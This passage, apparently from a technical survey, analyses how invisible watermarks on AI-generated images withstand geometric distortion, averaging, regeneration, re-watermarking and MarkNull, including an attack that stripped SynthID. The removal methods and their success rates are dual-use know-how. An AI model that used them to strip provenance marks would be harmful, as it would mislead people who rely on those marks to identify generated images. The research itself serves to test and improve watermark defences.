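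If each symbol has q possible values instead of two, a random replacement differs from the original with probability 1 − 1/q, and the limit rises to that share of the symbols. With four values, the limit is 75%. It is tight, because Francati and colleagues also describe codes that tolerate any share of changes below it. Their argument for the limit covers undetectable codes like Gunn and colleagues', but it doesn't depend on undetectability or the attacker's computing power. Their 2026 revision states that the limit holds even if the detector is allowed to wrongly report a fixed share of random strings as marked.

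The argument depends on the changes being random. If an attacker flipped every bit, the mismatch would be 100%, but the detector could recover the original string by flipping them back. A mismatch near 50% rules out recovery only if the changes have destroyed the connection between the bits and the original string.

Francati and colleagues generated watermarked pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with Stable Diffusion, estimated the starting noise, and counted how many of its signs no longer matched the code. About 10% were wrong before any distortion. Noise, blur and colour adjustments raised this to at most 26%, even when they visibly damaged the picture. JPEG at quality 15 raised it to 32%, and the detector still found the mark. They then trimmed 15 pixels from each side and enlarged the picture to its original size, a change that a viewer would be unlikely to notice. In their detailed example,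 this left 48% of the signs wrong, and detection failed on all of the more than a thousand pictures they tested.

Misalignment accounts for almost all of that 48%. Trimming and enlarging the picture moves its content outwards from the centre, by up to 15 pixels near the edge. A sign stays in the right 8-pixel cell only where the content has moved by less than about 4 pixels, which is a central square with about 7% of the cells. If those cells keep their 10% error rate and the rest are as likely to be wrong as right, the overall error rate is 47%.

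Other tests by Francati and colleagues suggest that the failure came from moving the picture's content, although they attribute it to resampling, since enlarging the picture recalculates every pixel. Shrinking the picture to 312 by 312 pixels and enlarging it again also recalculates every pixel but leaves the content in place, and only 12% of the signs were wrong. When they cropped the picture and filled the gap with black, which also leaves the content in place, 17% were wrong. When they shrank the picture and put a black border around it, which moves the content, about 50% were wrong.

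The test with cropping and black filling is especially useful because its images resemble what a detector would have after reversing the crop. Its error rate of 17% is well below the 32% at which the detector still worked. Francati and colleagues call the mark "irretrievable", but they report no attempt to restore the picture's original size before reading it. Their proof gives no reason to think such an attempt would fail, because the crop moved most of the signs instead of replacing them with random ones. This makes the attack more like StirMark's than like the random replacement in the proof.

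### What the theory of latent marks establishes

Yeh and colleagues claim more broadly that all marks in the latent image or its starting noise have inherently limited robustness. Their analysis assumes that the generator's denoising network makes the smallest possible average error, that each generation step can be reversed exactly, and that the image encoder exactly undoes the decoder. Under these assumptions, different latent images come from different starting noise, so any distortion that changes the latent image also changes the recovered noise. They argue that the Fourier–Mellin transform does not cancel this change.

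This says little about detection, because a detector doesn't require a perfect match. Their next result is more informative. It limits how much running the generator backwards can magnify a small difference between two latent images. The factor is at most

√(1 − ᾱ<sub>T</sub>) / √(1 − α<sub>0</sub>)

where α<sub>0</sub> measures how much of the image remains after the first step of adding noise and ᾱ<sub>T</sub> how much remains at the end. If α<sub>0</sub> is 0.999 and almost nothing remains at the end, the factor is about 32. Yeh and colleagues combine this with similar factors for the other parts of the system and obtain a condition under which the detector is certain to find the mark.

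A distortion that breaks the condition may still leave the mark detectable, because the factor of 32 is a maximum and a detector can succeed without a guarantee. Part of the proof also assumes that noisy pictures have a log-concave distribution, which can have only one peak, whereas a collection of very different pictures is more likely to have many. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about denoising and reversibility may not hold in practice. Their StirMark results are stronger evidence than the proof of where these marks fail. Those results conflict with a remark in the main text that Tree-Ring, unlike HSQR, is not vulnerable to rotation.

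A stronger mark would allow more room for error, but it can spoil the pictures. Yeh and colleagues measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Doubling the strength of both parts of RingID's pattern raised FID from 45 to 429, and doubling the strength of HSTR's pattern raised it from 45 to 188. They recommend post-hoc marks instead, which don't involve the diffusion model. The failures of StegaStamp and VINE show that making a mark post-hoc isn't enough on its own, although neither is among the methods they recommend.

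They also say that geometric attacks are "greatly ignored nowadays" in tests of watermarks on AI-generated images. For example, the main comparison in *ClusterMark* by Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues (2025) covers compression, blur, two kinds of noise, colour changes and regeneration, but no shifts, rotations or crops.

Some cropping tests keep part of a picture at its original position and fill the rest with black, which *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) calls "fake cropping". This tests whether a mark survives the loss of some pixels but not whether the detector can find it after the remaining pixels move. Two marks, MBRS and CIN, were trained on fake crops. Fernandez and colleagues found that after a real crop, the detectors for both recovered about half the bits correctly, no better than guessing. They say that Gaussian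 Shading has similar limitations, which is consistent with its failure in Kong and colleagues' test.

### Learned resynchronisation

Designers have again responded by adding a second signal that helps the detector realign the picture. One such system is for autoregressive image generators, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of starting with noise. Each token represents a pattern from a fixed list and describes roughly one patch of the picture. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for marking AI-written text. The key determines which patterns in the list are green, and the generator favours green tokens. The detector converts the picture back into tokens and counts the green ones.

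Converting the picture back into tokens often doesn't recover the original ones. In tests on 1,000 pictures, only 66% of the tokens matched even without distortion. JPEG compression at quality 25 reduced the match to 31%, a ten-degree rotation to 2%, and a horizontal flip or a crop to 1%. Jovanović and colleagues retrained parts of the system to recover more of the original tokens, but that could not compensate for patches that had moved. They rejected exhaustive search because it is slow and raises the false-positive rate.

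They instead hide a different 32-bit message in each quarter of the picture, using an existing post-hoc mark called WAM that can carry different messages in different places. The detector identifies the message in each part of the picture, then tries a range of angles to find the two perpendicular lines that best separate the four messages. The lines show the angle of any rotation, and the order of the messages shows whether the picture was flipped. Together they also reveal a crop if one corner of the picture remains.

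In one example, an unmarked image would have had a 5 × 10<sup>−38</sup> probability of scoring as high as the marked one. Flipping the marked image horizontally raised that probability to 66%, so the mark was undetectable. Flipping it back restored the original probability.

Fernandez and colleagues' SyncSeal predicts the distortion instead of searching for it. One network adds a faint pattern to the picture. A second network takes a distorted copy and estimates where its four corners lay in the original. Those four points are enough to determine any combination of shifting, rotating, stretching, flipping and perspective. The program then reverses the distortion and passes the picture to the ordinary watermark detector. The two networks are trained together on randomly distorted pictures, mainly to minimise the error in the predicted corners.

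Fernandez and colleagues added SyncSeal to several existing marks. Each cell of the table gives the result without SyncSeal, then with it. The figures are the percentage of bits read correctly for the first four marks, and the percentage of pictures detected at a 1% false-positive rate for Tree-Ring.

| Mark | Rotation by 30 degrees | Crop to half | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 49 → 100 | 50 → 83 | 50 → 84 |
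| MBRS | 50 → 88 | 50 → 57 | 50 → 63 |
| TrustMark | 50 → 99 | 53 → 92 | 51 → 97 |
| WAM | 50 → 100 | 99 → 97 | 68 → 98 |
| Tree-Ring | 0 → 94 | 1 → 72 | 2 → 77 |

SyncSeal also did better than the four-message layer on images from autoregressive models. Detection rose from 1% to almost 100% after a 30-degree rotation, and from 1% to 95% after a change of perspective. Both tests were outside the older layer's design range, which covered only rotations of up to 20 degrees and certain crops. SyncSeal took about 12 milliseconds to estimate the distortion, compared with 565 for the older layer.

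These gains are strong evidence that geometric distortion hides many current marks from detectors without erasing them. Reversing a rotation raised Tree-Ring's detection rate from 0% to 94% without changing the detector or strengthening the watermark pattern.

The corrections are approximate. The predicted corners were off by an average of 4 pixels after geometric distortion alone and 7 when the researchers also changed the colours, blurred the picture or compressed it. With a strong change of perspective and halved contrast, the average error was 90 pixels. Coarse patterns can tolerate an error of a few pixels, but a mark from the 1990s that needed alignment to within half a pixel would remain unreadable. The precision each mark needs may explain why SyncSeal helped MBRS much less than it helped TrustMark after a crop.

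Like Pereira and Pun's template, SyncSeal can correct only changes that follow one rule across the whole picture. It handles perspective, which their template did not, but it cannot straighten a local bend. It also cannot recover a picture's original size after resizing. This matters for a generator that makes pictures in several sizes, but not for detectors that always work at one size. Adding a second signal takes extra computation and can slightly disturb the main mark. MBRS's accuracy on undistorted pictures fell from 98% to 95% with the second signal.

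One advantage of SyncSeal over exhaustive search is that it produces a single alignment, so the detector computes one score and doesn't need a higher threshold to allow for billions of attempts.

The security of learned synchronisation is less clear. An attacker might remove the synchronisation signal and then rotate the picture slightly, as Herrigel and colleagues did with templates. SyncSeal spreads its pattern through the textured parts of the picture, so it has no obvious peaks to remove, but Fernandez and colleagues tested it only against ordinary distortions. Jovanović and colleagues use a post-hoc mark for their own synchronisation layer, and they note that such marks are generally much easier to remove by passing the picture through a diffusion model. The synchronisation signal could therefore be easier to remove than the mark it protects.

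### How much training on distortions explains

Training on real geometric distortion seems to explain part of the difference between marks. MBRS and CIN were trained on crops that left the remaining pixels in place, and they failed when the picture moved. Stable Signature's reader was trained on real crops and resizing, and its mark survived both shifts and crops in Kong and colleagues' test. SynthID-O, which was also trained on random distortions, did well against rotations and flips, though only in Google's own tests.

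The distortions used in training do not reliably predict which ones a mark will survive. Stable Signature's standard training included no rotations, yet its mark remained detectable after a 15-degree one. StegaStamp's training moved each corner of a 400-pixel picture by up to 40 pixels. A 15-degree rotation moves the corners by as much as 59 pixels in one direction, so StegaStamp's failure at that angle is unsurprising. But Kong and colleagues' 20-pixel shift is equivalent to about 16 pixels at that size, well within the training range, and their detector found 26% of the marks. The blank strip at the edge may have interfered with decoding, or training on many small, uneven movements of the corners may not have prepared the decoder for one large shift of the whole picture.

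For marks in the starting noise, the shape of the pattern and the way the detector reads it matter more. RingID's rings look the same after a rotation about the centre, so the mark survived rotation without a network trained for the purpose, but a shift or a change of size alters them. Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom-code mark assign each bit to a fixed cell of the latent image, so neither has built-in resistance to movement. Their designers could train a separate network to realign the picture, as SyncSeal does, or let the detector try a limited range of shifts and sizes, which would require more computation and a higher threshold.

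## Removing the mark by estimating or rebuilding the image

Realignment can recover a mark that StirMark has displaced, but not one that has been removed. In 2000 and 2001, researchers in Geneva and Erlangen worked on attacks that remove the mark. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001) describe the goal as producing a picture from which no processing, however complex, could recover the mark, though they admit that many removal attacks only damage it.

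They argued that StirMark largely missed this threat. Its few simple smoothing filters did not use the statistics of the picture or the mark. An attacker who used those statistics could remove more of the mark with less damage to the picture.

### Treating the mark as noise

A marked picture y is the sum of the clean picture x and the mark w. The attacker has only y and wants x. Photo restorers have the same problem with film grain, and their filters work on watermarks too. One that the Geneva group used, the adaptive Wiener filter, estimates each clean pixel as

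x̂ = ȳ + (σ<sub>x</sub>² / (σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²)) × (y − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the average of the surrounding pixels, σ<sub>x</sub>² measures how much the clean picture varies in that area, and σ<sub>w</sub>² measures how much the mark varies. The filter, which doesn't require the key, keeps only part of each pixel's difference from that average, and keeps less where the mark accounts for more of the local variation.

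In the example picture, the mark changes every pixel by 2 levels, so σ<sub>w</sub>² is 4. In a patch of sky where the clean picture varies by only 1 level, the filter keeps a fifth of each difference and so removes four fifths of the mark. In grass that varies by 40 levels, it keeps 99.75% of each difference and removes almost none of the mark. If half the picture is sky, the expected score falls from 12.8 to 7.7. A harsher filter that sets all small differences to zero would remove the mark from the sky entirely and lower the score to 6.4, just above the threshold of 6. The picture may look better, since the sky is smoother.

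Voloshynovskiy and colleagues attacked the mark in the grass by guessing its sign at each pixel and pushing the pixel the other way. A pixel brighter than its neighbours is slightly more likely to carry a +1. If pixels typically differ from their neighbours by 10 levels, this guess is right about 58% of the time. Pushing each pixel by 8 levels then removes an average of 8 × (0.58 − 0.42), or about 1.3, of the mark's 2 levels. With the mark also cleared from the sky, the score falls to a little over 2. The texture of the grass hides a change of 8 levels, which would be obvious in the sky.

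In the group's own benchmark, neither commercial product's mark survived any of three noise-removing filters in any of five pictures, while a mark designed by Pereira survived 93% of the time. The filters were designed for marks that are simply added to the picture, which Pereira's was not. Holliman and colleagues had already reported in 1999 that they could remove Digimarc's mark by predicting it from neighbouring pixels.

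One of the group's results is less convincing. After filtering and pushing, three different marks in a portrait had bit error rates of 60% to 80%, which the researchers took as proof that the messages were unreadable. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so an 80% error rate in a 64-bit message is 4.8 standard deviations worse than guessing, and an owner could recover most of the message by reversing every bit. The attack had pushed too far and inverted part of the mark, a danger the researchers knew of and had tried to avoid by randomising their changes.

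Su and Girod worked out how to design a mark that resists this kind of filtering. Under their power-spectrum condition, the mark's strength at each frequency should be a fixed fraction of the picture's. If that fraction is 1/400, the best filter of this type removes 1/401 of both the mark and the picture, and the expected score stays at 12.8. The attacker can bring the score to zero only by subtracting the picture too. The proof assumes that pictures are random noise with the same statistics throughout. Real pictures aren't, but the Geneva group's more realistic models led to similar advice, which was to put most of the mark in edges and texture and little of it in smooth areas.

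### Averaging many marked pictures

An attacker with many pictures can estimate the mark without such filters. If the attacker has copies of the same picture with many different marks, averaging them removes the marks and leaves the picture. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* puts the number of copies needed at about ten. Most people who collect AI-generated images instead have many different pictures with the same mark, and averaging those cancels out the pictures so that the mark remains.

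In 2024, Yang, Ci and colleagues, in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, tried this on twelve marks. They averaged n marked pictures, averaged n unmarked ones, and subtracted:

estimated mark = (1/n) × (sum of marked pictures − sum of unmarked pictures)

The second average removes features that most pictures share, such as a bright sky at the top. For pictures like the example, the leftover variation is 40 × √(2/n), where n is the number of pictures in each group. With 800 pictures, it is 2 levels, the same as the mark. With 10,000, it is about 0.6, and the pattern is clear. The attacker can then subtract the pattern from any picture with the same mark.

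Subtracting an estimated pattern worked on marks whose pattern hardly depends on the picture. At a 1% false-positive rate, subtracting a pattern averaged from 5,000 pictures cut detection of Tree-Ring marks from 100% to 14%. The subtraction removes the faint ripple that Tree-Ring leaves in the pixels. Averaging only five pictures cut detection to 8%, but this was because the average still contained traces of the pictures, and subtracting those damaged the image.

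The attack again inverted some marks instead of erasing them. It lowered the bit accuracy of RoSteALS, a mark added by a trained network, to 24%, so flipping every bit would raise the accuracy to 76%. An attacker could avoid this by subtracting less. Gaussian Shading's accuracy fell to 56%, but subtracting its large pattern left visible flaws. Averaging exploits the reuse of one encryption for many images.

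Marks that adapt to the picture, including HiDDeN, SSL and Stable Signature, kept bit accuracies above 95%, so Yang and colleagues recommend them. For fixed patterns, they suggest giving each user several keys, although they found that averaging could still work on a collection with several patterns. A calculation suggests why. If the example's owner rotates among ten patterns, the average contains each at a tenth of its strength. Subtracting ten times the average removes whichever pattern the picture contains, but also subtracts the other nine. The total change is about 6 levels, which gives a PSNR of 32 decibels. The attack still works, but it needs far more pictures and does more damage.

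### Rebuilding the picture

A regeneration attack needs only one picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, describe it as two steps. The first converts the picture into some other description, such as a diffusion model's latent image, and adds random noise. The second uses a model to reconstruct a clean picture from the noisy description. In symbols,

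x̂ = A(φ(y) + noise)

where φ makes the description and A reconstructs the picture. If φ leaves the picture unchanged and A is an ordinary noise-removing filter, this is close to the attack of 2001, and Zhao and colleagues include such filters as one case.

A small added signal can disappear at each stage. Stable Diffusion's latent image contains 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, and the encoder keeps what most affects the picture's appearance, so it may discard a faint pattern. The added noise obscures much of what remains. The model then fills in the missing detail based on the pictures it was trained on. Those pictures did not contain this mark, so nothing in its training would lead it to restore the mark.

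Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every detector, even one with the key and the unmarked original. Suppose the mark moves the description by a total distance Δ and the attacker adds noise of standard deviation σ to every number in it. A detector with a false-positive rate ε then misses at least this share of marked pictures:

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − ε) − Δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1.16 times Δ, a detector with 1% false positives misses at least 93%. But this can require a lot of noise. In the example picture, a change of 2 levels at each of 65,536 pixels gives a distance of 2 × √65,536 = 512, so noise added directly to the pixels would need a standard deviation of 594, more than twice the full black-to-white range of 255. The guarantee is useful only when the description shrinks the mark greatly. Real attacks succeed with much less noise because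 real detectors don't have the original.

In tests on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures, regeneration removed over 99% of the marks made by SSL, RivaGAN and an older frequency-based method. StegaStamp's marks resisted removal until the researchers added a lot of noise, which also made the pictures worse. They resisted partly because they are much more visible than the other three methods' marks.

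Tree-Ring resisted these attacks. Its mark affects the whole scene, so a marked picture differs far too much from an unmarked one for the proof to be useful. The attack is also meant to preserve the scene's layout, which carries much of the mark. Zhao and colleagues concluded that designers should move towards such marks.

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a later attack, CtrlRegen, that starts from fresh noise, which contains no mark, instead of adding some noise to the marked picture. The original picture only guides the new one's content and layout.

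Regeneration has also become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image-editing models as noise removers, without adapting them to the mark. They tested the method on six protection schemes, including two watermarks and several patterns meant to prevent imitation of an artist's style or manipulation of a face. They report that the method outperformed specialised attacks, and that larger, more advanced models removed the protection better.

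*Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the damage by rebuilding only part of the picture. One network predicts which pixels matter most to a mark, and another redraws them.

### Substitute detectors and UnMarker

Another approach is to search for a small change to the image that makes the detector fail. Without a copy of the target's detector, Hu and colleagues trained several watermarking systems and searched for changes that defeated all of their detectors at once. Such changes might also defeat the target if its detector has learned to rely on similar features. Cao and colleagues write that these attacks generally fail against initial-noise marks, which makes sense because detectors for those marks analyze the image very differently.

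UnMarker, published in 2025, attacks watermarks without a substitute detector. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that UnMarker's designers reasoned that any mark robust enough to survive ordinary editing must alter the strengths of the picture's frequencies. One version disturbs the high frequencies, where faint added patterns tend to be. The other uses learned filters to disturb the low frequencies. Both limit how much the picture's appearance can change.

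In Cao and colleagues' tests, detectors for eight watermarks that carry messages still read an average of 92% of the bits after UnMarker, which took more than 700 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. These results don't support Iqbal's description of UnMarker as able to remove any watermark with little computation. *DeMark* (2026) reports a time of up to five minutes and a noticeable loss of quality.

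### Writing a second mark over the first

In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) removed marks by adding new ones. They tried six post-hoc marks as attacks on eight research marks. Applying the same method again with a different message was the most damaging attack on most of the post-hoc marks.

Adding a second mark wouldn't have removed a spread-spectrum mark from the 1990s. If someone adds a second random pattern of strength 2 to the example picture, the overall variation rises from 40 to 40.05 and the first pattern's score falls from 12.8 to 12.78. The key puts the two patterns in unrelated places, so they hardly affect each other. Many trained networks have no separate key, and the same network probably embeds every message in much the same way, so a second message replaces the first.

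The attacker first has to know which method the owner used. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the method from a single picture. It was right for 95% of new pictures like those it was trained on and 88% of pictures from a different collection. They then used the classifier's answer to choose the second mark. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures in the second collection that the detector still found at a 1% false-positive rate. The last two columns show regeneration attacks at strengths that did no more damage to the pictures than re-watermarking.

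| Mark | Re-watermarking | Regeneration by diffusion | Regeneration by compression network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Video Seal | 5 | 26 | 93 |
| Stable Signature | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| StegaStamp | 22 | 98 | 100 |
| Tree-Ring | 28 | 96 | 98 |
| ZoDiac | 46 | 98 | 99 |
| WAM | 86 | 35 | 1 |
| RoSteALS | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Re-watermarking was much more effective than regeneration against StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, but much less effective against WAM. RoSteALS remained detectable in nearly every picture, but its bit accuracy fell to 75%, too low for its error correction to recover the message. After the attack, a company could therefore still recognise its own mark but could not read which customer made the picture.

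Removing a post-hoc mark by re-watermarking the image usually requires a copy of the program that embeds the original mark. Anyone can obtain the programs for these research marks, but Google doesn't publish SynthID's networks, and Bulychev and colleagues didn't test SynthID. The attack also leaves a new mark, which the attacker could use to claim the picture.

### How much it helps to know the method

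Bulychev and colleagues' results give one measure of how much knowing the type of watermark helps an attack. When they specified that a picture had a Tree-Ring mark, detection after the attack fell to nearly zero. When the attack relied on the classifier to identify the mark, 28% of the marks survived. The classifier mistook 62 of 500 Tree-Ring pictures for unmarked ones, so the attack left them unchanged. These pictures could account for almost half of the surviving marks.

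The organisers of Erasing the Invisible, a removal contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, also separated attackers who knew the watermarking method from those who didn't, and gave neither group the key. According to Bulychev and colleagues, those who knew the method removed the marks more thoroughly. WAVES, a benchmark published the same year, had tested 26 attack variants and found regeneration among the most effective of those that don't use knowledge of the method. Together these results support the Geneva group's complaint about StirMark, that a mark's survival under general-purpose attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who has studied it.

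Under Kerckhoffs' rule, designers should expect such an opponent anyway. The classifier gives them more reason to do so, since a company can't keep its method secret if the pictures reveal it.

### MarkNull and SynthID-Image

MarkNull, the attack by Cao and colleagues, targets every type of mark at once. It exploits the slight correlation that remains between a diffusion model's finished latent image and its starting noise. The attack uses a public model to estimate that noise, then changes the latent image until the correlation disappears, while limiting the visible change. For post-hoc marks, it relies on the same effect as regeneration, because the public model's decoder can't reproduce most of the added pattern.

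Cao and colleagues tested MarkNull and earlier attacks on 100 pictures for each of nine marks. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of bits read correctly. Tree-Ring has no message, so its row gives the percentage of pictures detected at a 1% false-positive rate. CtrlRegen+ is a version of CtrlRegen, and SleeperMark is built into the generator's denoising network.

| Mark | Diffusion regeneration | CtrlRegen+ | UnMarker | MarkNull |
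|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 70 | 53 | 100 | 55 |
| RivaGAN | 62 | 58 | 88 | 60 |
| HiDDeN | 62 | 60 | 64 | 61 |
| Stable Signature | 49 | 48 | 93 | 49 |
| VINE | 92 | 69 | 99 | 65 |
| SleeperMark | 100 | 89 | 100 | 43 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 | 92 | 99 | 42 |
| Pseudorandom code | 97 | 52 | 91 | 51 |
| Average of the eight | 79 | 65 | 92 | 53 |
| Tree-Ring (pictures detected) | 78 | 31 | 46 | 43 |

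Cao and colleagues report an average bit accuracy of 53.14% for nine marks, but the average covers only the eight with messages. It also makes the removal look more complete than it was, because Gaussian Shading and SleeperMark fell below 50% and offset the marks that stayed above it. The eight results are on average about 7 percentage points away from the 50% expected by guessing, although their combined average is only about 3 points away. If Gaussian Shading's message had 256 bits, as in its designers' version, reading 42% of them correctly would be more than 2.5 standard deviations below chance. A detector that looked for unusually bad matches as well as good ones could still find some of these marks. Cao and colleagues don't report how many pictures a detector would flag for the marks with messages.

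The proof for MarkNull also has a gap. It shows that MarkNull removes the correlation between the new latent image and the old starting noise, whereas Tree-Ring's detector measures how closely the noise it recovers from the new picture matches the key. The two are related, but the correlation can vanish while the match remains, and the detector still identified 43% of Tree-Ring pictures after the attack.

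Even so, MarkNull was effective against the toughest marks, SleeperMark and Gaussian Shading, which stayed almost perfectly readable after ordinary regeneration and UnMarker. A faster version, which takes half a second per picture, brought the average to 57%.

Cao and colleagues also made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them, and asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether they had a SynthID mark. MarkNull and seven other attacks, including ordinary diffusion regeneration and UnMarker, removed the mark from all 20. Only regeneration by a compression network failed, on all 20. With 20 successes in 20 attempts, we can be 95% confident that an attack's true success rate is above 86%.

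SynthID's defeat doesn't contradict Google's own tests, which covered only everyday distortions. It also didn't depend on MarkNull's new idea, since the 2023 regeneration attack was among the attacks that succeeded.

### Why results for the same mark differ

Studies often disagree about how well a mark survives an attack. Cao and colleagues used the settings that the designers of a diffusion regeneration attack had published, and Tree-Ring survived in 78% of their pictures. Bulychev and colleagues limited how much the attack could damage a picture, and Tree-Ring survived in 96%. Zhao and colleagues could remove StegaStamp by adding enough noise, but it survived in 98% of pictures when Bulychev and colleagues limited the damage. Both marks appeared weaker in the studies that allowed more visible damage.

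For UnMarker, cropping seems to matter more. Cao and colleagues detected 46% of Tree-Ring pictures after UnMarker, while Pleimling and colleagues report 18% when the attack includes a 10% crop. Yeh and colleagues found that a 10% crop on its own leaves only 11% of Tree-Ring marks detectable. Misalignment could therefore explain most of UnMarker's apparent success in removing this mark. If so, enlarging and realigning the picture might make many of the marks detectable again.

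How robust VINE looks depends on which attack a study tries. In Cao and colleagues' tests, its detector read 92% of the bits after diffusion regeneration. But Pleimling and colleagues could destroy the mark by cropping 0.7% of the picture, about 4 pixels out of 512. Kong and colleagues had also defeated it with a larger crop, so an attacker would have no reason to rebuild the picture.

Bit accuracy can also make similar results look different. Zhao and colleagues report that regeneration removed RivaGAN's mark from at least 98% of pictures, while Cao and colleagues' detector still read 62% of its bits correctly. But Zhao and colleagues counted the mark as detected only if at least 23 of its 32 bits (72%) were correct, so the average picture in Cao and colleagues' test would have fallen below their threshold.

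### What removal costs in image quality

All these attacks change the picture, and how much they appear to change it depends on the measure used. Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of RivaGAN marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels. Their compression networks produced blurrier pictures than diffusion did but scored better on the two quality measures, because neither measure is sensitive to blur.

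Cao and colleagues combined five computed measures into a single score, where higher is better. MarkNull averaged 3.93, ordinary diffusion regeneration 3.78 and UnMarker 3.02, so MarkNull's advantage over regeneration is mostly the range of marks it defeats. A milder version of MarkNull that still removed SynthID from every picture had a PSNR of 25.4 decibels, or a typical change of 14 brightness levels. The original StirMark changed the colours by at most 1.5 levels, apart from the effects of moving and resampling the picture. Many of MarkNull's changes may be hard to see, but its designers' claim that they are imperceptible rests on computed scores.

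An attack that redraws the picture as if it were the next frame of a video had the lowest quality score, 1.58. It cut Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 51% and reduced Tree-Ring detections to zero, but it also shifted objects in the scene. Both marks depend heavily on alignment, and MarkCleaner failed without its small displacements, so the attack may have worked as much by misaligning the marks as by removing them.

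Bulychev and colleagues found that re-watermarking damaged images less than half as much as the strongest regeneration attacks did. This is expected because designers build watermarking programs to change images as little as possible.

### Content-dependent and layered marks

A mark that depends on the picture resists averaging, because there is no single pattern to recover. Regeneration can still remove it, since that attack doesn't require knowledge of the pattern. HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature all resisted averaging, but after regeneration the detector could read no more than 62% of their bits. Regeneration defeated SynthID, which also depends on the picture's content.

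Iqbal tried using two marks at once, with HiDDeN's in the high frequencies and StegaStamp's in the low ones, because each version of UnMarker attacks only one of those ranges. StegaStamp was still readable after the high-frequency attack, and HiDDeN was still readable after the low-frequency one. Using both attacks in turn removed both marks but caused more visible damage. Adding a second mark also makes the picture worse before anyone attacks it. The defence relied on the known gap in each version of UnMarker, but regeneration covers all frequencies in one pass. In the studies above, regeneration defeated HiDDeN easily and StegaStamp at higher strength.

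Pleimling and colleagues tried to train the protective patterns of two schemes against their own attack. They built the image-editing model into the design process and searched for patterns that survived it, but neither attempt worked. They suggest putting more of the signal in low frequencies, as VINE does. This is close to the advice of 2001, but VINE is sensitive to cropping, so low-frequency embedding also needs some way of restoring alignment.

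Cao and colleagues tested a different defence, which looks for signs of the attack instead of the mark.

### A stronger version of the 2001 attack

For marks added to a finished picture, regeneration is the older estimation attack with a much better model of what pictures look like. The Geneva group's filter used only the average and variation around each pixel. It could remove the mark from smooth areas such as sky but not from textured areas such as grass, so designers could hide the mark in texture. A diffusion model can replace the grass with equally convincing grass that has different blades, so texture is no longer a safe place to hide a mark. The attacker also no longer needs to work out what the mark looks like.

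In 2001, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues pointed out that good compression removes a mark for the same reason that good filtering does. *DeMark* suggests that the principle can still work without a generative model. Its attack keeps only the few components needed to describe the picture and discards the rest, including much of the mark.

Initial-noise marks are harder to remove because they follow Su and Girod's advice almost as fully as possible: the mark has nearly the same statistics as the noise that shapes the picture. They resist ordinary regeneration, as the theory of 2001 would suggest. CtrlRegen and MarkNull overcome that resistance with a public image generator similar to the one that made the picture, and attackers had nothing comparable in 2001. Even so, CtrlRegen+ left Gaussian Shading with 92% of its bits, and MarkNull left 43% of Tree-Ring pictures detectable.

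Generative models have also changed who can carry out such an attack and how quickly it improves. In 2001, improving the attack required developing better statistical models of pictures and watermarks. Pleimling and colleagues improved removal only by switching to a better generative model built for other purposes.

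## Whether any watermark can withstand an unrestricted attacker

Every attack described so far defeated some marks and failed against others. A designer can therefore always hope that the next mark will survive them all, and in 1998 Petitcolas and colleagues expected marks to improve as ciphers had. But could any mark withstand an attacker who can change the picture in any way that leaves it worth having? If not, poor design doesn't fully explain the failures of the 1990s.

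### Herley's argument about distant versions

By 2002, new marks survived many of the attacks that had broken the first ones. Herley (2002), in *Why Watermarking is Nonsense*, called this "an illusion of progress". Herley argued that most published marks protect the marked picture and everything close to it, but an owner also needs protection for versions that are far from it and still valuable, such as a mirrored or recoloured copy.

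A mirrored copy can be very far from the original if we measure distance pixel by pixel. The pixels in the 256-by-256 example picture vary by 40 levels around their average. If mirroring replaces each pixel with an unrelated one, the two pictures typically differ by 40 × √2, or about 57 levels, as do two completely different pictures with the same average and variation. A detector that treated every picture within that distance of a marked one as marked would constantly report marks in unrelated pictures.

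A designer can handle mirroring by having the detector also test a mirrored copy. Testing all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns raises the example's threshold only from 6 to about 6.3, so protecting against a change can be easy once the designer has thought of it. But no formula determines which changes people will accept in a picture, so the designer can't check that the list of changes is complete, and an attacker needs to find only one that is missing. In the 1998 tests, mirroring defeated four of the six products and StirMark's bend defeated all six.

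Herley's argument doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible. The acceptable versions of one photograph are a tiny share of all possible pictures, so a detector could in principle recognise all of those versions and still rarely flag anything else. The argument is strongest as a warning that surviving a long list of attacks doesn't show that a mark will survive the next one.

Herley also assumes that the attacker has access to the detector. Suppose an attacker knows five acceptable changes, and each has an independent 30% chance of being one that the designer overlooked. With a detector, the attacker can try them one at a time and keep the first that works. This succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>), and the final picture contains only one change. Without a detector, the attacker can pick a single change and succeed 30% of the time, or apply all five together. Applying all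 five could also succeed 83% of the time, but the picture is then damaged by every change, and the attacker never learns whether the attack worked.

Some altered copies of a picture therefore remain valuable but are no longer protected by the watermark, whether or not the attacker has a detector. Without a detector, the attacker can only guess which alterations will produce such a copy. StirMark relied on chance, combining several slight distortions. This worked in 1998 because the distortions were barely visible and such copies were so common that a random bend nearly always produced one.

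### Moulin's reply

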